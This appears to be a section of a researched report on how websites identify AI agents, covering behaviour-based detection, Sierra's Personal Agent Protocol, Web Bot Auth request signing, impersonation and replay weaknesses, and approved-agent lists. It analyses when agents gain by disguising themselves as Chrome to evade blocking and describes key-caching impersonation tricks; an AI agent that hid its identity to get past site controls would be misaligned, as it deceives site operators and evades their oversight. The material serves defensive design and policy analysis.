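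These disadvantages affect agents that the site has let in, so the inequality for disguises understates the incentive to use a false name. It sets the value of access under the honest name at the full V, but a higher price or a poorer page would make that access worth less.

### Judging behaviour instead of names

Cequence advises sites to look at what a session does and pay little attention to its name. A visitor that only opens the sign-in page and fails to sign in every time is abusing the site, whether it identifies itself as Chrome or a well-known agent. Pogorelec reports that in a sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products, while about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. These figures support saving the strictest checks for a few sensitive actions. A site could let agents read and compare freely, then ask for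 further proof before a payment, a change of payee or a change in who controls the account.

Judging behaviour in this sense differs from detecting machines. A bot score estimates how machine-like a visitor is, which is no longer a good guide to whether it will do harm. At a global consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had bot scores too low to trigger conventional detection, so a site relying on those scores would have missed nearly 2.9 million attempts. The harmless agent at the telecom carrier, by contrast, did score as automated.

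Rules about behaviour, like the request limits mentioned earlier, give nobody a reason to change an agent's name. They also apply equally to a small operator's unknown agent and to Meta's.

The approach works less well when the behaviour isn't distinctive. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, notes that undeclared and disguised agent sessions behave like people. Hundreds of thousands of failed logins are easy to spot, but a thief with one working password may sign in once and look at a bill, just as the customer or the customer's agent would. The evidence also takes time to build up, and the money may be gone before a bank has seen enough. Kang and colleagues' classifier did poorly after only three requests.

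A site that judges visitors by their behaviour has to monitor all of them if it doesn't know which ones are agents. Detailed records of everyone's clicks and typing reduce the privacy even of people who have never used an agent.

Several of the autumn's disputes would remain even if sites knew exactly how each agent behaved. Yelp wants payment from the operator of an agent that reads its reviews, however well the agent behaves. Amazon's terms depend on whether an agent has identified itself. And if a well-behaved agent orders the wrong thing, the shop can't learn whom to contact from a log of its clicks. Knowing the operator's name helps, but one operator may have millions of users, so Cloudflare proposed in November letting sites act against a single account behind a shared agent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

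### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October 2026, the AI company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", a standard meant to give businesses an option between blocking an agent and letting it do everything its user can. Sierra and Meta are developing it with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The developers write on the protocol's website that both sides are wasting effort, "with companies trying to detect agents and agents trying to avoid detection".

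Suppose a user wants an agent to return a jacket:

1. The agent reads poppy.json, a file at a fixed address on the shop's website. It lists what the shop offers agents, such as programming interfaces or an AI agent of its own, and where users sign in.
2. The agent checks that the sign-in server also lists the shop's domain. The two records have to agree, much as in a pair of DNS lookups.
3. The user signs in on the shop's own page and decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both.
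4. The agent deals with the shop within those limits until the user or the shop revokes its access. If it needs ordinary web pages, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the shop applies the same limits there.

A company can set different conditions for different tasks. In the website's hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, but the user must sign in before an agent can see a reservation, and must approve any booking. In conversations, each side also states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

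This would address much of JPMorgan's objection, because the agent wouldn't need the customer's password and could be limited to viewing the account. But a company may still choose to let agents sign in with a password. Through the protocol, an operator that is open about its agent also gets a direct connection, which is faster and more reliable than clicking through pages designed for people. In the inequality, b falls at businesses that take part, and honest access becomes more valuable.

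But businesses still decide which agents to allow, so they can block an agent even if it identifies itself. Amazon, JPMorgan, Schwab, Delta and Yelp were not among the developers named at the launch. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* noted that day that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined either, although Taylor also chairs OpenAI. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify were already supporting a rival protocol run by Visa.

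The standard went through four drafts in a month, according to *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026), and version 1.0 came out in November. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, cites Sierra as saying that every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically, that Muse looks for it first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 design partners are involved. The post also reports that, on 17 November, the files at three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury all still used version 0.4. That version is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't use them. Signed approvals were still listed as future work, as were payments tied to a particular approval.

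## Web Bot Auth: signing requests to prove an agent's name

The Personal Agent Protocol helps only at businesses that have published its file, and most web visits have no such arrangement. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signed requests, is for those visits. Meunier and Major designed it so that a site can recognise a returning visitor even if nobody at the site has ever been in touch with the operator. The current draft dates from 1 September 2026.

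### From a key pair to a checked request

The operator does the first two steps once, and the other three happen at each visit:

1. The operator generates a private key and the matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a short file that sits at the same path on every participating domain: `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. Before the agent sends a request, its software signs selected parts of it with the private key and adds three header fields.
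4. The site reads in one of these fields which domain the visitor claims to belong to. It fetches the directory from that domain, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
5. The site picks out the right key and checks the signature and its expiry time. If both are in order, it attributes the request to the directory's address.

That address is the agent's identity under the protocol. A site can log the address and use it to limit, admit or block the agent, as it now does with IP addresses and user-agent strings. Until the fifth step succeeds, the address is only a claim, and the draft forbids sites from basing any rule on it.

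### One signed request

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, recorded a request that ChatGPT's agent made to a test page on 4 August 2025. These are its three signature fields, with the long values cut short:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
Signature: sig1=:1AxfqHocTf69...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
    created=1754340838;keyid="otMqcjr17mGy...";
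    expires=1754344438;nonce="_8jbGwfLcgt...";
    tag="web-bot-auth";alg="ed25519"
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the site can find the public key |
| Signature | The signature itself, a long number written as text |
| Signature-Input | Instructions for checking the signature, made up of the parts below |
| The list in parentheses | What the signature covers: the site's domain, the type of request, the page's path and the Signature-Agent field |
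| created, expires | Times in seconds since 1970. The signature dates from 20:53:58 UTC and lasts one hour |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, which shows the site which key in the directory to use |
| nonce | A random value, by which a site can notice a second use of the same signature |
| tag | The purpose of the signature, since websites also use signed requests for other things |
| alg | The signature method |

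A request can carry several signatures, so the label "sig1" shows which fields belong together. The current draft also puts the label in the Signature-Agent field. Google already does this, but OpenAI's instructions to site owners still give the older form, which sites may still accept.

To make the signature, the agent's software wrote out the four covered parts line by line, added the values from Signature-Input and signed the resulting text. The site has to rebuild exactly the same text from the request it received, or a genuine signature will fail. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that built its own check for ChatGPT's requests, lists mistakes that cause this, such as treating everything after the question mark in a web address as part of the path, or putting a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value. Its engineers found such mistakes by running real requests through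 Cloudflare's software and comparing the text it produced with their own.

The signature method, Ed25519, uses points on a curve, which software can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Everyone knows a starting point B. The operator keeps a number a secret and publishes the point A = aB, and working back from A to a would take an impractical amount of computing. To sign a text M, the software derives a secret number r that is different for every text and computes R = rB. A hash function then turns R, A and M into a number h. The signature consists of R and the number s = r + ha. The site computes h for itself and checks that

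sB = R + hA.

The equation holds for a genuine signature because sB = rB + haB. If someone alters one character of the text, h changes and the two sides no longer match. Finding an s that fits the altered text would require the secret number a.

The same request named ChatGPT in its signature headers but had the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, which Willison at first thought was dishonest. A signed agent can keep Chrome's string so that pages work properly and still identify itself through the signature. But a site that checks only the user-agent string will record the agent as a person using Chrome.

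### Three visitors to an airline

Suppose an airline checks signatures, admits Google's agent, and turns away bots it doesn't know. Google's signed requests include the domain agent.bot.goog.

The first visitor is Google's agent. The airline finds the key in the directory and checks that the signature matches it and hasn't expired. The airline then attributes the request to agent.bot.goog and shows the agent its fares.

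The second visitor is a scraper that writes the same domain in its Signature-Agent field. It doesn't have Google's private key, so it signs with its own. If it gives the fingerprint of its own key, the airline finds no such key in Google's directory. If it copies the fingerprint of Google's key, the airline finds that key, but the signature doesn't match it. Meunier and Major call the first result "unverified" and the second "invalid", and advise sites to distinguish between them, because a genuine request can also be unverified if the operator's directory is offline. The airline may not attribute the request to Google in either case.

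A longer version of the trick could still fool a site that looks up keys by fingerprint alone. The scraper first visits under its own domain, and the site saves its key. The scraper then returns, claims Google's domain and signs with the same key. The site finds the saved key, confirms that the signature matches and attributes the visit to Google. Google could not notice or prevent this, because the site never fetched Google's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the address where it was published.

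The third visitor sends no signature. It may be a customer using Chrome, an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or a scraper in disguise. Meunier and Major hold that the airline has learned nothing about this visitor, including whether it is a machine and whether it is hiding anything. Their draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they write that it gives no grounds for doing so. The airline can refuse the request and ask for a signature. An agent that can sign can then try again, but a customer's browser has nothing to sign with.

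### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. The encrypted connection to the directory proves that the named domain served the key when the site fetched it. Together, they prove only that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key that signed the request.

Web Bot Auth does not prove who runs an agent. A scraper's operator could register a domain that looks like Google's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The check would succeed, and the site owner would have to notice that the domain isn't Google's. To identify the company behind an agent, a site owner or bot detection engineer still needs another way to connect the company with the domain.

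Jonathan Hoyland raised a related problem at the working group's November 2025 meeting, according to IETF minutes (2025): anyone can copy someone else's public key into their own directory. The copy doesn't let them sign anything, and because a signature must cover the Signature-Agent field, they can't relabel the real agent's requests as theirs. The draft also recommends that the directory's server sign its replies with each key it lists, which someone with only a copied public key could not do.

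A signature also does not prove that the agent is harmless. The attacker who tried stolen passwords at a marketplace in October could have signed all 414,210 visits under a new domain, and every signature would have been valid.

Web Bot Auth doesn't identify an agent's user or record what the user has allowed. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks the agent as one that end users can control, rather than one that only its operator directs. A careful customer and a ticket hoarder who both use ChatGPT send requests with signatures from the same domain.

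The draft covers a complication that mattered in the Perplexity dispute, where a company's agent may have been using browsers rented from BrowserBase. A request can carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the rented browser, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The site can then tell the browser company's customers apart, which Cloudflare's fingerprint could not do. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent's operator authorized the browser to act for it. They also help only if both companies choose to sign.

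### Copied signatures

The draft recommends that signatures last at most 24 hours, to limit the reuse of copied requests. ChatGPT's signature lasted one hour. Willison's post contains it in full, but readers could not use it once an hour had passed since the visit.

What someone can do with a copied signature also depends on which parts of the request it covers. It must cover at least the site's domain and the Signature-Agent field. If it covers only those, a copyist could use it to request any page of that site or submit any form. The signature on ChatGPT's request also covered the path and the type of request, so a copy could only repeat the same type of request to the same page. A signature covers the contents of a submitted form only if the agent adds a separate digest of them. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch a page.

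A site can reject repeats by remembering each nonce until its signature expires. This takes more work for a large site, because its many servers have to share one record and check and update it in a single step. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this.

Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, thought this kind of signature might be too weak for the purpose. Patton and Hoyland proposed including a value derived from the encrypted connection, so that a signature copied to another connection would fail. The September draft doesn't require this. Meunier and Major chose not to tie signatures to the connection, so that a signature can pass through the intermediaries that stand in front of many websites. This makes the protocol easier to adopt, but copied signatures remain usable for a while.

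### New keys and new addresses

Operators should replace their keys from time to time. The operator adds the new key to the directory and removes the old one when it expires. The directory's address stays the same, so sites continue to recognise the agent. Castle, a security company, published a copy of OpenAI's directory. It contains the key that signed Willison's request, with an expiry date of 8 August 2025, so OpenAI had four days left to publish another key or extend that one.

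If someone steals a private key, the operator cannot revoke it directly. The operator can delete the public key from its directory, but each site goes on accepting the key until it refreshes its saved copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so if a site saved one just before the operator removed the key, the thief could impersonate the agent there for almost 24 more hours. Meunier and Major name short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but these do little against a thief who can use the key to make new signatures.

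Sites also have to keep their saved keys when a directory is unreachable. Otherwise, a brief outage at the operator would invalidate its keys at every site.

An operator can abandon its domain as easily as it can replace a key. If sites block one domain, the operator can register another and start again with a clean record, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this. A block therefore hurts a scraper with a week-old domain much less than it hurts OpenAI, which would lose a name that site owners know if it moved. A site shouldn't treat an unfamiliar signed visitor much better than an unsigned one, because abusers would soon learn to sign. To decide whether to trust a signed visitor, the site needs a record of the domain's past conduct or somebody else's list of trusted domains.

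### Compared with IP lists and user-agent strings

| | User-agent string | Published IP addresses | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Anyone can copy it | Hard to fake, but other customers of the same cloud may share listed addresses | Needs the private key, or a copied signature that hasn't expired |
| Cost to the operator | Almost none | High for dedicated addresses | A domain, a directory that stays online and some computing for each request |
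| Cost to the site | A text search | Keeping lists up to date, or two DNS lookups | Fetching and storing keys, and a calculation for each request |
| Portability | Works from any network | The operator must update the list when it moves | Works from any network, unless an intermediary alters a signed part |

Signatures are clearly harder to forge and more portable, but they introduce modest new drawbacks, some of which are easy to overlook. For example, the visitor chooses which directory the site will fetch, so an attacker could name a machine inside the site's own network or a file that never finishes loading. The draft advises sites to refuse private network addresses and to limit the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time.

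Checking a signature also makes the visitor wait. Google suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly send the page first, check the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the visitor's later requests. This is reasonable for a page of fares but would be a poor idea for a payment. A site could instead check one signature and give the agent a temporary pass, which saves work but adds another credential that could be stolen.

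### Privacy

An agent that signs its requests gives up its anonymity by design. Meunier and Major write that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. They also warn against tying a key to one person, since sites could use it to track that person. They recommend keys that stand for a company or a role.

OpenAI can easily follow this advice because all of its agent's users share one domain. It is harder for someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop, because a personal key at a personal domain would identify them to every site the agent visits. The software's developers could put the same key in every copy, but then anyone could extract it and pose as the agent. They could also keep the key on a server and sign each request there, but then they could see which sites people's agents visit. Signing therefore suits agents that run on their operator's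 machines much better than agents that run on the user's own, although sites have more trouble recognising agents on users' machines.

Several people at the November 2025 meeting worried about what would happen if sites came to expect signatures. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks which prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling. Eric Rescorla wanted to preserve anonymous browsing and thought the group should protect sites from heavy traffic without telling individual bots apart. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) later proposed a way to limit bots without naming them.

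Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity itself or only use it as a proxy for its behavior, and said it seemed a poor proxy. Her objection is strong when the concern is load or abuse, but weaker when an agent places a wrong order, because the shop then needs someone to contact.

Meunier answered that the aim was also to get bots fair access to the web. Signing is voluntary, so Gillmor's price checker can keep working as before unless shops start blocking visitors without a signature.

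### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI began signing its agent's requests early. DataDome (2025) dates the first signatures to 25 July 2025, ten days before Willison's test. By 2026 the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work was signing its requests too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that check the signatures automatically for the websites they serve. At launch this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so relatively little could go wrong during the visits its signatures covered.

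Google published its instructions for site owners on 4 May 2026, when some of its agents were starting to sign their requests (Google, 2026). It still calls its use of the protocol experimental, partly because websites have spent decades building systems and policies around IP addresses and user-agent strings.

Most site owners who check signatures probably do so through a company that filters their traffic. SeatGeek, which built its own check, seems to be an exception. With Akamai or Cloudflare, the owner picks "ChatGPT Agent" or a similar entry from the company's list and never handles a key. This is convenient, and it means site owners rely on those companies' lists.

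Signing remains rare overall. Arkose's figure for unverified agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 implies that at most 2.3% of agent sessions among its customers were signed, assuming that Arkose counted a valid signature as verification. Wang and colleagues expect such gaps in voluntary schemes, since malicious operators can ignore them and even well-meaning ones may not use them consistently.

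### The working group's timetable

Nottingham (2025), in *Web Bot Auth*, argued for an IETF working group on the subject and wrote that the community appeared to be converging on cryptographic identity. The group's charter was approved on 23 October 2025, according to the IETF's log of the group's history, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025). The charter set an April 2026 deadline for sending two specifications to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards. One was to describe how bots prove their identity, and the other how they convey further information about themselves. Advice on running the system was due in August 2026.

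The convergence was incomplete. At the November meeting, less than two weeks after the approval, so many participants questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. One chair, David Schinazi, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter. The IETF (2026) agenda for the following July's meeting gave 40 minutes each to the signature draft and Rescorla's anonymous alternative.

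The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, four months after the deadline for finishing such a specification. The draft had not gone to the steering group by then, and it will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless Meunier and Major update it. Details may still change, as the form of the Signature-Agent field already has. Companies have not waited for the standard. The group disagrees less about how to sign requests than about what sites will do to visitors who don't sign them.

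### Whether signing pays

Under the earlier inequality, an agent gains from using a false name when b > d(1 + P/V) + c/V. Here b is the chance of being blocked under the honest name, d is the chance that the disguise is detected, P is the penalty for detection, V is the value of access, and c is the cost of the disguise.

If a site demands a valid signature from every visitor that claims to be a certain agent, d is practically 1 for an impostor. With the earlier values of V = 10, P = 20 and c = 0.5, the threshold for b becomes 3.05. Since b is a probability and can't exceed 1, using the false name is never worthwhile. But the site can demand signatures only if the real agent signs all of its requests. Google-Agent doesn't yet, so an unsigned visitor with that name might be genuine, and the site has to check the IP address instead.

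Signing doesn't change d, P or c for an agent posing as Chrome, so with d = 0.2 the disguise is still worth 3.5. Signing can make honesty the better choice only by lowering b, the share of honest agents that are blocked. Suppose a site used to block 80% of honest agents because it couldn't tell them from impostors, and blocks 30% now that it can check their names. The value of honesty then rises from 2 to 7, and the operator does better to sign. If the site's owner objects to the agent itself and blocks it every time, honesty is worth nothing and the operator still does better with the disguise.

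The site could respond by being stricter with unsigned visitors. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter leaves out techniques for telling unsigned bots from people, so the protocol doesn't help the site choose which unsigned visitors to refuse. If the site refused a random share f of them before looking for disguises, the disguise would be worth (1 − f)(8 − 4) − 0.5. This reaches zero only when f is 0.875, when the site would also be refusing seven out of every eight human customers.

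## Lists of approved agents and who controls them

A valid signature identifies a visitor, but the site's owner may not recognise the name. Few owners have time to look into every operator, so many use a list that another organisation keeps. Cloudflare keeps the best-known list, and Visa and Mastercard keep their own for shopping agents. Engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon have also proposed a format that would let anyone publish such a list.

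### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare has long kept a list of verified bots, most of which work for a single company. In August 2025 it added a class called signed agents, for software that many different users direct. Lee, in *The age of agents*, set out three criteria:

- Users generally direct the agent, rather than one company.
- The agent's infrastructure, such as a cloud browser, signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare checks the signatures.
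- The agent complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents.

Operators applied through a form in their Cloudflare accounts. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two rent out cloud browsers, so a site that admits them also lets in whatever agents their customers run. Browserbase wrote that it would "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but how far sites can rely on that assurance depends on how well Browserbase checks those customers.

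Cloudflare put its own cloud browser in the new class on the same day, so it now decides whether to list competing cloud browsers. It always gives its own browser a bot score of 1, though, so customers can see that the traffic is automated.

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into its list of verified bots. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot qualifies only if it identifies itself honestly, by a signature, a published list of IP addresses or reverse DNS. It must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate and have no record of evading site owners' wishes. Each entry shows what the bot does and whether one operator or many users control it. The wider directory, BotBase, also covers badly behaved bots, so being listed there does not mean a bot is approved.

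Being verified now gets a bot less than it used to. Site settings once let all verified bots in by default, but Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that the site's setting for each category of bot would decide. Suppose ChatGPT's agent visits a travel site that joined Cloudflare in October 2026 and kept the default settings:

1. Cloudflare checks the signature and finds a verified entry in the agent category.
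2. It looks up the site's setting for agents, which by default blocks them on pages with advertising.
3. It blocks the agent from an article about hotels that carries advertisements, but lets it open a booking page that has none.

If Cloudflare recognises an unverified bot, it blocks the bot from both pages by default. The site owner can change these settings, and large customers can write rules for particular bots.

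### The payment networks' lists

A shop that blocks most bots may still want the ones that have come to buy something. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are meant to let it recognise them. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how both build on Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent's developer registers with the payment network, which puts the agent's public key in its own directory.
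2. The agent signs its requests to a shop and includes a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying.
3. Cloudflare, or another company that filters the shop's traffic, fetches the key from the directory, checks the signature and the tag, and rejects copied requests.

Cloudflare planned a single setting with which a shop could admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, past its other bot defences.

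Under ordinary Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its key at its own domain and needs nobody's approval. Here the payment network publishes the key, so if it removes an agent from the directory, shops lose both the network's recommendation and the key they need to check the agent's name. The announcement gave no criteria for registration. Card networks have good reason to vet agents, because fraudulent purchases cost them and their banks money, but less reason to help an agent that pays by bank transfer. Each network runs a separate directory, so a developer whose agent uses both networks' cards presumably has to register twice.

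### A list that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a much simpler kind of registry, a text file of web addresses, each leading to one agent's keys. Anyone could keep such a file and share it on a public server or by email. There might be separate registries for academic crawlers and search engines, and a site could load several at once.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), the current draft, adds a "card" on which an operator describes its agent. The card can give the agent's name and purpose, a contact address, the robots.txt instructions the agent follows and how many requests to expect. Nearly all the fields are optional, and operators fill them in themselves. A scraper's operator could describe it as an academic project, so the registry's keeper still has to decide which descriptions to believe.

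The draft also lets a registry notify sites when it removes an agent, which could help after someone steals a key. Some registries may require sites to log in before reading them. That protects sensitive entries, but it would also make it harder for an operator to find out it is missing from a list.

### The entrenchment argument

Critics fear that lists of approved agents will protect companies that are already established. Their argument has four steps:

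1. Site owners adopt the default list of the company that filters their traffic.
2. Their sites challenge or block agents that aren't on it.
3. Getting on the list takes money, a large volume of traffic or an established reputation.
4. New companies, researchers and archivists therefore lose access that large companies keep.

In June 2026 the EFF applied this argument to the Web Bot Auth standard. It warned that sites could admit only preapproved bots and demand licence payments, which would shut out "researchers, archivists, and startups without the ability to pay". It added that signatures would make it easier to block competitors and dissidents. The EFF does support the working group's other aim, protecting sites from bots that overload them.

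A month before the signed agents programme began, Hogg and Hwang (2025) made a similar case against Cloudflare's blocking tools in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*. They asked whether Cloudflare might block a new crawler that competed with one of the company's partners. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approved of the signatures but thought that Cloudflare's signed agents programme "looks and feels like a moat".

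Some of the loudest critics sell scraped data or the tools to collect it. In *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, Bright Data's chief executive, Or Lenchner, calls Cloudflare a toll booth and then advertises products that keep data flowing "regardless of the attempts to block". Blocking raises Bright Data's costs but also gives customers a reason to buy its products. Sarah McKenna, who runs the web data company Sequentum, told the IETF in November 2025 that major business and policy decisions depend on web data. McKenna's slides, *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, add that legal threats are so common that nobody talks about their scraping. Such threats help explain why these companies would not want to sign their requests.

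### How many sites use the default list

In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear give Cloudflare's own figures for its reach. Hogg and Hwang took their figures from surveys of the web.

| Share that uses Cloudflare | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All websites | More than 20% | Weiss and colleagues |
| The most-visited websites | 36% | Weiss and colleagues |
| Websites behind a reverse proxy, a server that filters or speeds up traffic | Over 80% | Hogg and Hwang |
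| The market for software against bots and denial-of-service attacks | Over 82% | Hogg and Hwang |

Hogg and Hwang also write that 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be right if only a fifth of websites use Cloudflare at all. An agent that Cloudflare doesn't list can still reach most websites, but it may have trouble accessing over a third of the most popular ones. Cloudflare has few large rivals whose lists could make up for that.

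These figures count Cloudflare's customers, not how many of them leave its settings alone, though many probably do. FutureCIO (2026) reported that the defaults planned for September would also apply to existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings. In the same month, 17% of Cloudflare's sites were blocking AI training and under 1% were blocking search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Cloudflare had been blocking training crawlers by default on new domains for over a year, so some of the 17% may never have chosen to block them.

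The best argument for lists of approved agents is that sites need some way to admit the agents they want. Without a list, the owner of a small shop would have to let in every bot, block every bot or investigate each one. But lists can meet this need without most sites using the same one.

### What happens to unlisted agents

Lee and Becker confirm that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Edge Network, which also sells bot protection, tells its customers that anonymous automation is "always treated aggressively" and that declaring an identity is the fast way to get access.

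But a site can only block the agents it notices, and most of those that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free controls. The EFF fears a web open only to preapproved bots, but that would be hard to enforce with signatures alone. Sites would still let in a scraper disguised as Chrome while blocking an archivist's crawler that gave its real name.

An honest agent that signs its requests but isn't on the list may be worse off than one that uses a false name. Its signature shows that it is a bot, and its absence from the list leaves the site no reason to admit it. Keeping a well-behaved operator off the list therefore gives it a reason to misidentify its agent. Lee and Becker describe this problem in another setting, writing that the advantage search companies get from using one crawler for both search and training "incentivizes new players to be evasive".

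Defenders of the lists can answer that small operators were already at a disadvantage, because sites judged visitors by their IP addresses, and addresses with good reputations are expensive. Now anyone with a domain can publish a key and build a record under one name. This is an improvement for newcomers, but a new key starts with no record, and its operator can't build one on a site that blocks unlisted bots.

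### What a listing costs

Until recently, Cloudflare required bots to send a minimum amount of traffic before it would verify them. In January 2025, its *Verified Bots Policy* set the minimum at more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would show up in the company's sampled data. A researcher who checked 200 pages a day could not qualify. An April 2024 copy of the policy also said that "a bot crawling one site is not valid". In August 2025, Nemethi reported that Cloudflare also removed bots from the list when their traffic dropped off and restored them when it returned.

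Cloudflare's current policy sets no minimum traffic and mentions no fee. The application process has also improved. In *BotBase for Operators*, Laxman reported in August 2026 that yearly new submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that operators found the process a "black box". Until then, staff had judged each application by hand against an internal rubric. Software now checks whether the bot is a duplicate and whether its signature or IP list works, and sends doubtful cases to staff. Applicants can see why they were rejected and try again. The claim that a listing is expensive is therefore much weaker than it was in 2025, at least for Cloudflare's list.

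Small developers can also gain access to sites through a listed company such as Browserbase, but they have to pay that company and depend on its reputation. If another customer misbehaves, a site may block everyone who uses the service. Amazon plans to avoid this on its agent platform by giving each customer a separate key. Cloudflare is testing a header in which an intermediary names the party behind each request.

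Lee and Becker write that bots that reproduce content in full can't be verified. This rule could exclude web archives, which reproduce full pages. Yet Cloudflare's documentation gives the Internet Archive as an example of a verified category. Either Cloudflare makes an exception for some archives or the example is out of date. In both cases, someone starting a new archive can't tell from the policy whether it would qualify.

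Even when listing is free, an agent may still have to pay to access a site. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promotes tools that let sites charge automated visitors. Cloudflare therefore helps sites sell access while keeping the list that affects which agents get in.

### Who gains and who loses

The verified categories include academic research and archiving, and the examples include the Library of Congress and France's national library. These are large institutions, so their inclusion is little evidence that a graduate student or a newly founded archive could get listed. Some research can't use a list because it depends on anonymity, as Gillmor's price checker does.

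The clearest evidence that large companies have an advantage comes from crawlers rather than agents. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it to prevent training also disappears from that company's search results. Willison (2026) called this "deeply unfair", partly because it puts other AI developers at a disadvantage. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can reach about twice as much content as leading AI companies.

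In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that sites that blocked AI training would block these crawlers too, but it changed the plan before the rule took effect. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label under a model shared with the three companies. A new setting lets a site publish an instruction against AI training and still admit those companies' crawlers for search. It also blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI outright.

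Site owners probably want this because they need search traffic, and they can still choose the stricter block. But three of the largest companies can crawl pages by promising how they will use them, while their rivals' training crawlers are blocked. Microsoft doesn't expect to support the new instruction until early 2027, so until then the promise does little to restrict its crawler.

Traffic figures are weak evidence of whether lists of approved agents cause concentration. In early 2026, Google accounted for 35.5% of verified bot traffic, Meta for 16.6% and OpenAI for 9.5%, according to a report using Cloudflare Radar data. Large companies run large crawlers, so their shares would be high even if Cloudflare approved every applicant. Rejection rates for small and large operators would be better evidence, but Cloudflare's announcements don't include them.

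As of early December 2026, no competition authority seems to have taken public action over any of these lists. The IETF told the Web Bot Auth working group to address the standard's effects on the web's openness and to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". That instruction covers the design of the protocol and gives the IETF no say over whom Cloudflare or Visa puts on a list.

### Designs that would reduce the risk

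If registries competed, an operator rejected by one could apply to another. A university library might keep a list of research crawlers, and a consumer group a list of shopping agents. Cloudflare has published demonstration software that loads several registries and checks each independently, and says it is working towards using registries in its own products. But site owners who never change their settings will get the default list, so competition would probably matter more if Cloudflare and similar companies offered other organisations' lists alongside their own. Competition could also favour registries that accept anyone who pays, so sites would need to drop registries whose members misbehaved.

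Open criteria would let operators know in advance what they had to do. Cloudflare publishes its policy, but its requirement of a "reasonable" request rate is vague. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a more measurable test in October. The company will keep checking whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when they receive a notice that they have sent too many requests. Applying this test equally may be awkward. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. If Cloudflare excused OpenAI but removed a small operator for the same conduct, the critics would have a strong case.

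The right to appeal matters more as the penalty grows. After repeated violations, Cloudflare may remove every bot that an organisation runs. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than a fifth of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". An organisation removed by mistake would lose the same status, though, and the policy provides no appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare. An independent reviewer with a short deadline could correct such mistakes, although abusers would use the procedure too.

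Researchers and people who want to remain anonymous would benefit most if sites applied the same limits to every visitor, whether or not their traffic was signed, and blocked those that exceeded them. Cloudflare's registry proposal describes something close to this, in which sites let everyone in by default and then limit operators that send too many requests. Cloudflare's products, however, block unverified bots by default.

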